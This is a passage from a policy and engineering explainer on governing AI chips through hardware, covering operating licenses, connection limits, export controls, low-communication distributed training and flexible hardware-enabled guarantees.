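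Combining two of these methods would cover some of their weaknesses. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a license with both a work budget and an expiry date, which the device checks offline. The device halts when the budget is used up or the license expires. For example, a license could expire after 30 days and carry a budget equal to 30 days of full use. An owner who slowed the clock would still use up the budget, and the license would still expire if the chip sat idle. To save computing for later, the owner would have to both leave the chip idle and falsify its clock.

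### How many licenses can a chip remember?

A chip whose licenses carry serial numbers instead of nonces must keep a record of which ones it has used, even after losing power. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to storing this record because an owner may be able to save a copy of its contents, use a license, and then restore the copy to use the license again. Signing the record does not prevent this, since the old copy also has a valid signature.

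Petrie prefers to use the chip's fuses, but each license permanently uses up one bit. Daily licenses for five years would need 1,826 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000 for a new chip designed for the purpose. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 spare bits, a chip could accept a new license every 18 days over five years, and the example cluster could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each 18-day period. With 30 bits, each license would have to last two months. For chips already in data centers, the renewal period may therefore depend more on spare memory than on policy.

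Restarts make the shortage worse because, in Petrie's firmware design, each one wipes the meter and so uses up another license. A chip with 100 spare bits that restarted once a week would use them all in less than two years. It would then have to stop for good or accept licenses without recording them.

O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to save the meter's reading instead. A capacitor could hold enough charge for the chip to copy the reading into flash memory as the power fails, or the chip could save it every hour. Saving it much more often would wear out the flash. The memory would need protection from the owner, for which they suggest a secure enclosure, and the design would have to withstand someone cutting the power at the worst possible moment. For chips that must keep records of their work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers holding the records in ordinary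 memory that is never switched off.

If a chip has no secure memory to spare, Petrie proposes that it send a request containing a random number (a nonce) each time it starts, then wait for the regulator's reply. This removes the limit on the number of licenses but makes every restart depend on the regulator. Licenses could not be stockpiled, because nobody can sign a reply to a nonce that the chip has not yet produced. The main version of the security blocks has the same problem, since their allowances return to zero when the power goes off. After a power cut, an air-gapped cluster would sit idle until someone carried new nonces out and the licenses back in, even if it had renewed the day before.

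Frequent renewal also weakens the few security blocks that use no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and every license reveals up to 50 of them to the owner. Petrie therefore gives these blocks monthly licenses and allows for about 100 in five years, including some for restarts. At worst, that would reveal half the secret. An attacker would then need about 2^25 guesses to forge a license, which would take about a year at one guess per second. With daily licenses, the owner could learn the whole secret in as little as 200 days.

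## How could chips limit how many of them work together?

An operating license controls how long a chip runs, but a licensed chip can still join a cluster of any size. A connection limit restricts the cluster itself, and relies on large training runs moving much more data between chips than most other AI work does.

### How much data a training run moves

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In data parallelism, a common way to divide the work, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. Each group then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how that parameter should change. The groups average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way, then begin the next step.

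Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 16,000 H100s, mostly in groups of 128. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that each step took 6.2 seconds. At 2 bytes per number, the traffic for each group is:

405 × 10^9 numbers × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes per step

810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

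Each group has to send its own gradient at that rate and receive the average at the same rate.

Running a finished model moves far less data in and out of a group of chips than training it does. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are word fragments, and 17 bits can identify any of Llama's 128,000 tokens. A group of 128 chips that reads 40,000 tokens a second therefore takes in about 85 kilobytes per second. The gradient traffic during training is about 1.5 million times greater.

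Developers can also split a model by its layers, so that each group of chips passes its intermediate results to the next. This method, called pipeline parallelism, needs less bandwidth, but still much more than sending text does. If the results for each token are 5,000 two-byte numbers, they take up 10,000 bytes. A link of 125 kilobytes per second could then carry the results for 12.5 tokens a second, while Llama's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

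As an illustration, the same report suggests limiting each group to that link speed, which equals 1 megabit per second. This is fast enough to send text but about 100 times too slow for training, even with methods that cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000. Without such methods, one exchange of Llama's gradients would take 75 days.

Loading the model onto the chips would also take 75 days. The report therefore proposes a physical switch that allows full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. The groups could use these full-speed periods to exchange gradients. But loading a model requires only inward traffic, so a one-way switch would let the model in and keep the gradients from getting out.

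Images and video are much larger than text, so a limit this low might rule out models that generate them. Scientific simulations also run across many chips, and Ansari found no published analysis of what threshold would stop the largest training runs but permit legitimate supercomputing.

### Slowing every link

The simplest connection limit caps the data rate of all of a chip's external links. The chip doesn't need to identify the chips it is connected to, so there is little to configure or falsify. However, the cap slows traffic to a neighbor in the same server as much as traffic to another building, so a cap low enough to prevent large training runs would also make large models very slow to use. For example, Llama 3.1 405B at 2 bytes per parameter does not fit in the memory of eight H100s, so even answering a question requires fast links among more than eight chips.

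The nearest real case is a US export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began the current controls on AI chips, covered a chip only if it passed two tests:

- The chip's links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, counting both directions and leaving out its connections to ordinary working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, came to at least 4,800. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers would just qualify.

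Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, met both of the rule's criteria. A chip that missed either one was exempt, so Nvidia kept the computing speed its customers wanted and slowed the links. The A800, its version of the A100 for China, had 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth instead of 600. The H800 had 400 instead of the H100's 900. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia could not ship the original chip with its links slowed by a setting that buyers could change back.

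Chinese companies used both chips to train and run language models. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released it in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It devoted 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data, which left fewer for computation, although an H100 would also have needed some of its units for communication.

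The gradient estimate helps explain why the threshold did so little to prevent training. Llama's 131 gigabytes per second for a group of 128 chips is about 1 gigabyte per second per chip, while the rule allowed almost 300 in each direction. Nvidia had also slowed only the links inside a server. The network ports connecting DeepSeek's servers ran at 50 gigabytes per second, the same as in a typical H100 cluster.

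A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the paragraph that contained the bandwidth test. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule was based on a chip's total performance and its performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. An official said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to reach similar performance. The new controls covered both the A800 and the H800.

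This is weak evidence against connection limits in general, because the 2022 threshold was hundreds of times too high to obstruct gradient traffic and did not limit the number of chips. It is better evidence of how a manufacturer responds to a numerical limit, since within months Nvidia was selling a chip just outside the rule.

The bureau remained interested in limiting clusters. Its 2023 request for hardware ideas referred to chips "being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items", and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects this wording to limits on networking between chips. Such a limit would depend on both which chips were communicating and how fast.

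### Full speed inside a group, a trickle outside

RAND's fixed set limits how many chips can work together by allowing high-speed communication only within a group that the manufacturer assembles, often called a pod. Inside the group, the owner could run a large model at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the chips would test for altered firmware or added chips and stop working if they detected either.

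Ansari cites a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second on communication outside the group, which could apply to each chip or to the group as a whole. If each of 128 chips could send 1 gigabyte per second, the group could send Llama's gradients in about 6.3 seconds, and a training step would take at most twice as long as it did for Meta. If the whole group had to share 1 gigabyte per second, sending them would take 810 seconds and training would be about 130 times slower, so only a shared limit would deter anyone.

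A regulator could also enforce the groups with network equipment, without changing the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes special switches between groups of existing chips, with inspectors and security cameras to confirm that nobody has rewired them. Metal shielding around each group would block hidden radio links. The report rates this version as highly feasible and expects it to take less than two years. Ansari similarly rates limits on external infrastructure as near-term, well ahead of limits in the chips themselves. However, a government that wanted to leave an agreement could expel the inspectors and reconnect the cables. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects modest near-term benefits from either version, mainly through infrastructure limits that states could put in place quickly.

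Fixed sets could also make it easier for a manufacturer to export its chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested this in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Under his plan, a company in a less trusted country could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without an export license, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features, such as fixed sets or bandwidth limits. He would not rely on these features for exports to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them. The Commerce Department has since dropped the framework that his plan would have amended.

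Within a data center, it is hard to find a good place to enforce the limit. O'Gara and colleagues point out that management software can show the layout of a whole cluster, but the owner may be able to tamper with it. Firmware on a chip, network card or switch is harder to alter, but each device has information only about its direct connections.

A few compromised devices could also undo the limit for all the others. O'Gara and colleagues warn that they could act as bridges, carrying averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. On the Llama figures, one unrestricted network port of 50 gigabytes per second could send a group's 810 gigabytes in about 16 seconds. If a central server did the averaging, each step would take about 22 seconds instead of 6. The owner would have to defeat the controls on only one chip in each group of 128, rather than on every chip as under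 a licensing scheme.

### Counting partners does not count the cluster

A fixed set of chips can't be changed, but a regulator might want to allow some owners larger clusters or reduce cluster sizes later. O'Gara and colleagues describe what they call an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of other chips before exchanging data. It communicates with no more than a set number of them, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise that number.

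A cap on the number of partners each chip can have does not limit the size of the cluster. Chips often average gradients in a ring, where each chip receives data from the one before it and passes data to the one after it. Even in a ring of 100,000 chips, each chip needs only two partners. To limit the cluster's size, someone has to examine all the connections and count every chip that data can reach, directly or through other chips.

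Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol that would make this possible in flexHEG, the proposed system that places a trusted guarantee processor beside each AI chip. An interlock would sit on the chip's only path for outside data and encrypt what leaves. The protocol works as follows:

1. The operator declares a network graph, a list of every chip in the planned cluster by ID and of which chips will send data to which.
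2. The guarantee processor beside each chip reads the graph and lists the chips to which its own chip will send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those chips. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a signed approval that can include limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version, it looks up the keys in a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key, a temporary secret for encrypting the data its chip sends.
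5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient, using that recipient's public key, and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy and can check that the authority has approved the sender.
7. The recipients load the session keys into their decryption circuits, and the job begins.

Suppose the authority allows clusters of up to 1,000 chips and an operator declares 1,001. The authority can approve 1,000 and leave one out. The operator could still connect the last chip's cables, but the chip could not read the data it received without the session keys. The other chips would ignore what it sent because they would have no session key for it either.

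The authority would also have to compare requests, because an operator could declare two clusters of 1,000 chips that had one chip in common, and that chip could pass gradients between them. The approval would need an end date too, or a cluster could keep running after the authority had changed its mind. Setting that date involves the same trade-off as setting the length of a license.

The version with a local table needs no reply from the authority. It protects the data from eavesdroppers, but it limits the cluster only if the table leaves out the keys of forbidden chips. A table listing only the 127 other members of a group would recreate the fixed set in software.

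### What encryption would cost

The interlock would have to encrypt data as fast as the chip sent it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work for an H100 by assuming about 75 simple operations for each byte. They compare this with the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers:

900 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 3%

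Encrypting all NVLink traffic would therefore take about 3% of the chip's computing power, or a similar share of its energy or board space. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its main memory would take about 11%.

They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude figure. Most of the H100's peak performance comes from circuits that multiply grids of numbers and are poorly suited to encryption, so the estimate is a better guide to the size of a dedicated encryption circuit than to the loss of speed. The H100 already has such a circuit for its connection to the server's main processor, but O’Gara and colleagues expect the NVLink ports to need their own. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add these circuits, because encrypted links also protect a customer's model from theft. If full encryption took too much computation, chips could authenticate a random sample of messages, which would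 take much less but provide weaker security.

To save work, each sender would use one session key for all its recipients. Anyone who broke into one recipient could then read all the sender's messages to the group and forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that never leaves the device. This would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping.

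Encryption also conflicts with a technique that speeds up training. Some network switches add up gradients in transit and send each chip the total. Nvidia calls its version SHARP. A switch can't add numbers it can't read, so Petrie and Aarne would make these switches full members of the encrypted cluster. Each would decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result. The switches would then need the same protection against tampering as the AI chips, and the authority would have to approve them too.

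### Repairs and spare chips

Chips in large clusters fail often enough to make a permanent group impractical without spares. Meta reported that faulty GPUs interrupted Llama's training 148 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a group of 128 would have about eight such faults a year. Some faults need only a restart, but if every one destroyed a chip, the group would lose about 23 in three years.

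If a chip in a fixed set fails, the owner cannot simply install a replacement, because the other chips would reject it. O'Gara and colleagues list how to update a group's membership securely as an open question. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing extra chips inside the enclosure from the start, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. Spare chips work best where every chip connects to central switches, as in Nvidia's racks. In a grid like Google's, where chips pass data through their neighbors, a failed chip also disrupts the routes around it.

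Spares would have to stay switched off until another chip failed. Otherwise, a group limited to 128 chips, with 23 spares, could run all 151 at once.

The approval protocol handles repairs more easily. The operator declares a new graph that replaces the broken chip's ID with the new chip's, and the processors create new session keys. An owner would gain nothing by reporting a healthy chip as broken, because that chip would not receive the new keys. But the job might have to wait for the authority's reply. A cluster as large and fault-prone as Meta's would need a reply almost three times a day for GPU faults alone, unless the authority approved some spares in advance.

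### Why any fixed number ages

A regulator might let each group consist of the chips that the manufacturer joins with its fastest links, but the size of these groups varies widely. For years, such a group was a single server. In the H200 servers that Cisco uses in its training clusters, NVLink joins eight GPUs. NVIDIA's newer NVL72 systems join 72 in a rack. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, the Blackwell generation doubles the NVLink rate to 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU, and its new switches allow even larger groups. NVIDIA still offers an eight-chip system in its later Rubin generation, while Google joins up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips in a single pod.

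A rule based on these boundaries would therefore treat companies very differently. Even if Ironwood chips were only as fast as H100s, a full pod at 40% utilization would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, while eight H100s would need almost a century.

A uniform limit on the number of chips would be fairer but would fit the hardware badly. A limit of 128 covers exactly 16 eight-chip servers, but only one 72-chip rack and part of a second. It would also allow more computing with each new generation of chips. 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 128 Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast, would need about two and a half years.

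A cap on a group's combined peak speed would not need updating as chips improved, but a regulator might still have to change it as developers learned to train capable models with less computation. An authority that approved each cluster could apply the new cap to the next job. With fixed sets, the new cap would apply only to newly made chips, and older sets would keep their original limits for as long as they worked.

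## Does a network limit still work when training can run over slow links?

The figure of 131 gigabytes per second for each group of chips training Llama assumes that the groups exchange gradients after every step. Since 2023, researchers have trained models using groups of chips that exchange much less data, much less often, with little loss of quality. A cap that would have severely slowed Meta's Llama run may barely slow a run designed this way.

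### Training apart, then comparing notes

Most of this work builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name is short for distributed low-communication training. As in ordinary data parallelism, each group has its own copy of the model. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Every group starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each group i trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, and ends with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
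3. Each group works out how far its copy has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and sends that difference to the others.
4. The groups average the differences and use the result to update θ, carrying over some of the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Every group copies the new θ and begins again.

With H = 500, the links carry one five-hundredth of the usual data. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model of 150 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computation. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, a thousandth of Llama's size.

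Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced the bandwidth needed further. Groups of chips sent the differences in pieces, kept training while the pieces were in transit, and rounded each number to 4 bits. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, chips spent 95% of their time computing over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 300 gigabits per second to reach the same level. The largest model they actually trained had 4 billion parameters.

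### The largest runs so far

Several teams have since trained larger models over real long-distance links.

| Run | Parameters | Groups | Links between groups | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Public internet | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 megabits per second in, 110 out | 94.5% of time spent computing |
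| Google's four-region run (2026) | 12 billion | 4 | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text, and it scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The Covenant-72B run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

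Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is a version of DiLoCo in which no group of chips waits for the others. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports an average benchmark score of 64.1% with the method and 64.4% with ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also reports nearly equal performance in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

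Google's main aim was to keep training through hardware failures, and the low bandwidth was a by-product. Access to power is another motive. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Companies therefore have reasons to improve these methods whatever regulators do.

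### What splitting a run costs

The more groups a developer uses, the more their copies drift apart between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect on loss, the error that training tries to reduce. With eight groups, loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two groups, the increase had disappeared by 2.4 billion parameters.

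A 1% difference in loss is more expensive than it looks. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that going from one group to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster. Under a limit of 128 chips per group, a developer with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups:

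1.5^(log₈ 780) ≈ 1.5^3.2 ≈ 3.7

On this estimate, the cap would make training much less efficient but wouldn't prevent it. The 100,000 chips would train about as well as 27,000 in one cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over links of 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as training in one place, and considers chip tracking a stronger control than bandwidth caps. Both estimates are extrapolated from Charles and colleagues' experiments, so they are not independent. Nobody has published a large run with hundreds of groups, and the efficiency loss may keep shrinking as models grow.

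*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the policy consequences, leaves open whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. Epoch AI thinks they are technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that internet projects will catch up this decade, because they will struggle to gather enough chips. That doubt is reasonable for volunteers and start-ups, but it applies much less to a company or government that already owns 100,000 chips in capped groups.

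The size of the groups may constrain such an owner more than the speed of the links, because each group has to hold the whole model. In the streaming version, Douillard and colleagues count five stored numbers for every parameter, or 20 bytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so they would run out at 32 billion parameters unless some of those numbers were moved to the server's ordinary memory, as in Covenant-72B. Developers can also split the model's layers between sites, which is called pipeline parallelism. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, still far from frontier size, that its developers trained this way over the internet, compressing the signals between layers.

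### One exchange under a cap

Covenant-72B shows what a cap would do to a real run. Each group trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between exchanges. It then sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes and saved the rest to add to later updates. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

72.7 × 10^9 parameters ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

The full set of changes, at 32 bits each, would have been 291 gigabytes. Each group also downloaded updates from up to 19 others, about 38 gigabytes in all.

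Under the stricter reading of Ansari's figure, each group would have to share 1 gigabyte per second, a limit that would have slowed Llama's training about 130-fold. A Covenant group would send its update in 2 seconds and receive the other groups' updates in 38, losing about 3% of its time. A group of 128 H100s would finish the same 30 steps in about three minutes, so the same transfers would take up a larger share of its time, but still less than a fifth.

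*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a limit of 1 megabit per second as an illustration. At that speed, sending the update would take 4.4 hours and receiving the others would take three and a half days, making the run about 250 times slower. Better ways of combining the updates could reduce the download, but the upload alone would make each round 14 times longer. The report allowed for methods that cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000. Covenant-72B cut it by a factor of about 2,200, measured the same way, so the illustrative limit still has a wide margin against this kind of training.

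### Work that hardly needs the network

Everything above concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than training on them.

A group that only writes attempts receives a recent copy of the model and sends back text, not gradients. Its copy can be out of date, often by two to five training steps. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters, this way with more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines writing attempts used four times as much computation as those doing the training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor in a single cluster, which suggests that developers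 still prefer a single cluster when they can get one.

This division of labor weakens a limit on group size. If a fraction s of the computation goes into writing attempts, only the remaining 1 − s has to happen inside one well-connected group:

largest job = group limit ÷ (1 − s)

At INTELLECT-2's ratio, s is 0.8, so a limit of 128 chips would allow a job of 640. At 95% it would allow 2,560.

The network is mainly needed to send new copies of the model to the other groups. A 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter is 64 gigabytes, which takes about a minute to send at 1 gigabyte per second and six days at 1 megabit per second. The one-way switch proposed for loading models at full speed would remove most of that delay, because reinforcement learning only needs to send a model in and text out, which the switch permits. The 48-hour wait between full-speed periods would still slow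 training, because the trainer could take only a few steps before the copies became too outdated.

Generating synthetic data takes even less communication. One model writes text to train another, and the groups of chips generating it don't need to communicate with each other until they deliver the text.

Inference, or running a finished model, also needs little network bandwidth when it handles only text, but some newer systems need more. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) models services that split the work of answering into stages and pass cached context (the model's stored calculations about a conversation) between separate pools of machines. *DualPath* (2026) describes servers that have the usual network port for each GPU plus a storage link of up to 400 gigabits per second for datasets, saved models and cached context. A tight bandwidth cap on each server would obstruct this legitimate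 traffic while letting the text from reinforcement learning through.

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that inference still uses a minority of AI's computing energy but predicts that it will eventually rival or exceed training. As inference's share grows, a network cap burdens more ordinary work. The cap also affects less of the work that makes models more capable as reinforcement learning and synthetic data grow.

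### What could a regulator limit instead?

A tighter limit on outside bandwidth still works against pretraining, but it would be a heavy burden on ordinary users. At 1 megabit per second, loading or backing up a model of Llama's size would take 75 days. Raising the limit to 100 megabits per second would cut that to 18 hours, but Covenant-72B's exchange would then take under an hour, and the run would be only three or four times slower. The tightest setting suits chips that only serve text from a model that rarely changes.

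A minimum delay on every message is a worse option because it would disrupt live services far more than training. Someone chatting with a model would notice an extra second, but a 20-minute training round would lose less than 0.2% of its time. Halving the speed of the run would take a delay of about 20 minutes, which would make live services impossible. Even then, training methods that keep computing while data is in transit would avoid part of the slowdown.

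*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that export controls could also cover the links inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory. Low-communication training still depends on both, so these limits would slow it. But memory speed also limits how fast a chip can generate text, so users of finished models would lose at least as much speed.

A limit on the total data a group may export looks better. A group of 128 chips handling text at the earlier Llama example's rate of 85 kilobytes per second would send about 7 gigabytes a day. A quota of 8 gigabytes would allow that service and put no limit on incoming data, so models would load at full speed. A Covenant group exported about 136 gigabytes a day. Under the quota, it could exchange updates four times a day instead of 68. Training for more steps between exchanges would recover some of the lost speed but somewhat reduce the model's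 quality. In the original DiLoCo study, going from an exchange every 50 steps to one every 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%. The quota also becomes stricter as models grow, because a similar update for a model of Llama's size would be about 11 gigabytes, more than a day's allowance. Owners might want such a quota, since a thief would need more than three months to export that model's weights. However, it would still block services that produce video, and it would treat attempts written for reinforcement learning the same as answers to customers.

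The other option is to count computation instead of connections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a guarantee processor that blocks any operation that would take a training run past a set total. Slow links don't help a developer under this rule, because splitting a run wastes computation and the developer would reach the total sooner, with a weaker model. People running small jobs would notice little apart from the overhead. It is hard to recognize that chips in distant groups, exchanging 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes, are working on the same run. The approval protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe could help, because it registers which chips exchange data, however slowly. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are harder to count, since most of the computation behind them looks like ordinary inference.

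A connection limit could still save inspectors some work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips behind a tight enough limit cannot have joined a large parallel training run, whatever their owner declares. Inspectors could rely on this to rule out the chips' use in pretraining, but they would need other evidence that the chips had not been used for months to generate training data for another model.

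## What do flexible hardware-enabled guarantees add?

An operating license or a connection limit works the same way whatever the chip is computing. In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor beside the AI chip would examine the work itself. The chip could then refuse one job and accept another of the same size.

The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA commissioned three reports on the idea, dated April 2025. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The second report, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering, and the third covers international agreements.

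### The parts of the design

In the full design, a secure enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, block it or sign a statement about it. If someone breaches the enclosure, the chip's secret keys are lost, and the AI chip can also destroy some of its circuits. The rules are software, so whoever holds the right signing keys can replace them later.

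Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would allow rules that a license meter cannot enforce. For example, the chips could halt a large training run unless the developer tested the model's abilities at regular intervals, or they could encrypt a finished model so that it would run only on approved chips.

Owners and foreign governments would have to trust the guarantee processor, so its design would be public. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing that design with physical scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers, run the same code on all of them and accept the majority result. Auditing a whole AI chip would be much harder, because it is far more complex and its maker treats the design as a trade secret.

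The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the chip's calculations. If it picked them at random, it would almost certainly catch an owner who had falsified 1,000 separate calculations:

1 − (191 ÷ 192)^1,000 ≈ 99.5%

The check would fail if the owner could also falsify the data that the processor reads.

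### Proof, rules, commitments and licenses

Suppose a government wants to cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP. FlexHEGs could support the cap in four ways:

- The chips could prove a claim. Each would sign receipts for its work, and the guarantee processors would combine them into a statement that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. The owner could still train a larger model but could not get such a statement for it.
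- The chips could enforce a rule. The guarantee processors would block any operation that took a run past the cap, whoever owned the chips.
- The owner could make a binding commitment to the cap for a fixed period, such as a year. The owner could not lift it early, and other parties could verify that it was in force.
- The chips could require a license for any run above the cap. The authority could refuse to sign one for reasons that no chip can detect, such as a failed audit.

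Proof of how a chip was used cannot by itself make the chip refuse a job. It also needs less physical protection than an enforced rule, because inspectors only have to be able to find signs of tampering afterward. A rule has to work even against an owner who no longer minds getting caught, so the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can bypass the guarantee processor. Commitments and licenses need the same protection as rules.

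Owners could also account for all of their chips' time to prove that they have not trained any model above the cap. If the receipts for permitted jobs and idle periods add up to the chips' full capacity, none is left for a secret run. But this works only for chips that have flexHEGs, so other governments would still have to look for chips without them.

Two rival states could each commit on condition that the other did the same. Neither would want to go first, so the overview suggests that they take turns, committing some of their chips each time. They could also promise to renew well before each commitment expired, so that a refusal would give the other side some warning.

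Verification might be enough to keep an agreement stable without any enforcement by the chips. The authors built a simple game-theoretic model in which states keep to an agreement if three conditions hold. A state that cheats must have no more than a 75% chance of winning the race before others detect the cheating. States must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they must not see winning as vastly better than the existing balance of power. Governments may disagree about all three, so the model is more useful for showing what stability depends on than for predicting what states would do.

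### What the authors doubt about the original vision

Dalrymple's original vision was more ambitious. Each device would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset by itself, without sending information to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The software would have no bugs, and nobody could tamper with the hardware. The rules would also limit future rules, so no later update could turn the chips into surveillance tools.

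*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Dalrymple and co-authors, concludes that key parts of this are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. One problem is that a chip cannot detect intent, such as whether a user searching a program for security flaws plans to fix them or exploit them. Many safety properties also cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a device to check them. Authorities would therefore need some information from outside the chip.

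The authors also doubt that anyone could justify fully trusting a device that had not yet been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, which the original vision was meant to avoid.

Limiting future rules is harder still. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language, then write a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Even if they succeeded, the governments in charge of the rules might refuse to limit their own power. A baseline ruleset, the set of uses a chip always allows, has a similar weakness, because nobody could force owners to install a fix for a loophole in it.

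The authors conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use flexHEGs for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, but without forced updates. Such a chip would refuse a job only under a rule its owner had accepted. That would suit an agreement between willing states but would not stop a smuggler or an unwilling government.

Davidad's undated talk *flexHEG* sets stricter criteria. An authority should be able to block computations even if the owner resists, but it should have to disclose its policies, and no update should let it spy on the owner. The hardware should be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. An isolated site could receive them through a data diode.

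The 100,000-chip cluster from earlier examples could perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in ten minutes, compared with 3.1 × 10^26 in three months. But ten minutes would leave owners little time to examine a new rule before it took effect. Davidad divides the design into six problems and acknowledges that some are not completely solved.

### Why the AI chip can be a black box

The interlock sits on the AI chip's only path for outside data, so the guarantee processor can record what goes in, control which other chips can read what comes out, and stop either flow. It needs no information about the chip's internal design and does not rely on the chip's own firmware. If an owner altered that firmware to give false reports, the chip still could not exchange data with an unapproved chip, because the interlock controls the encryption keys used to form a cluster.

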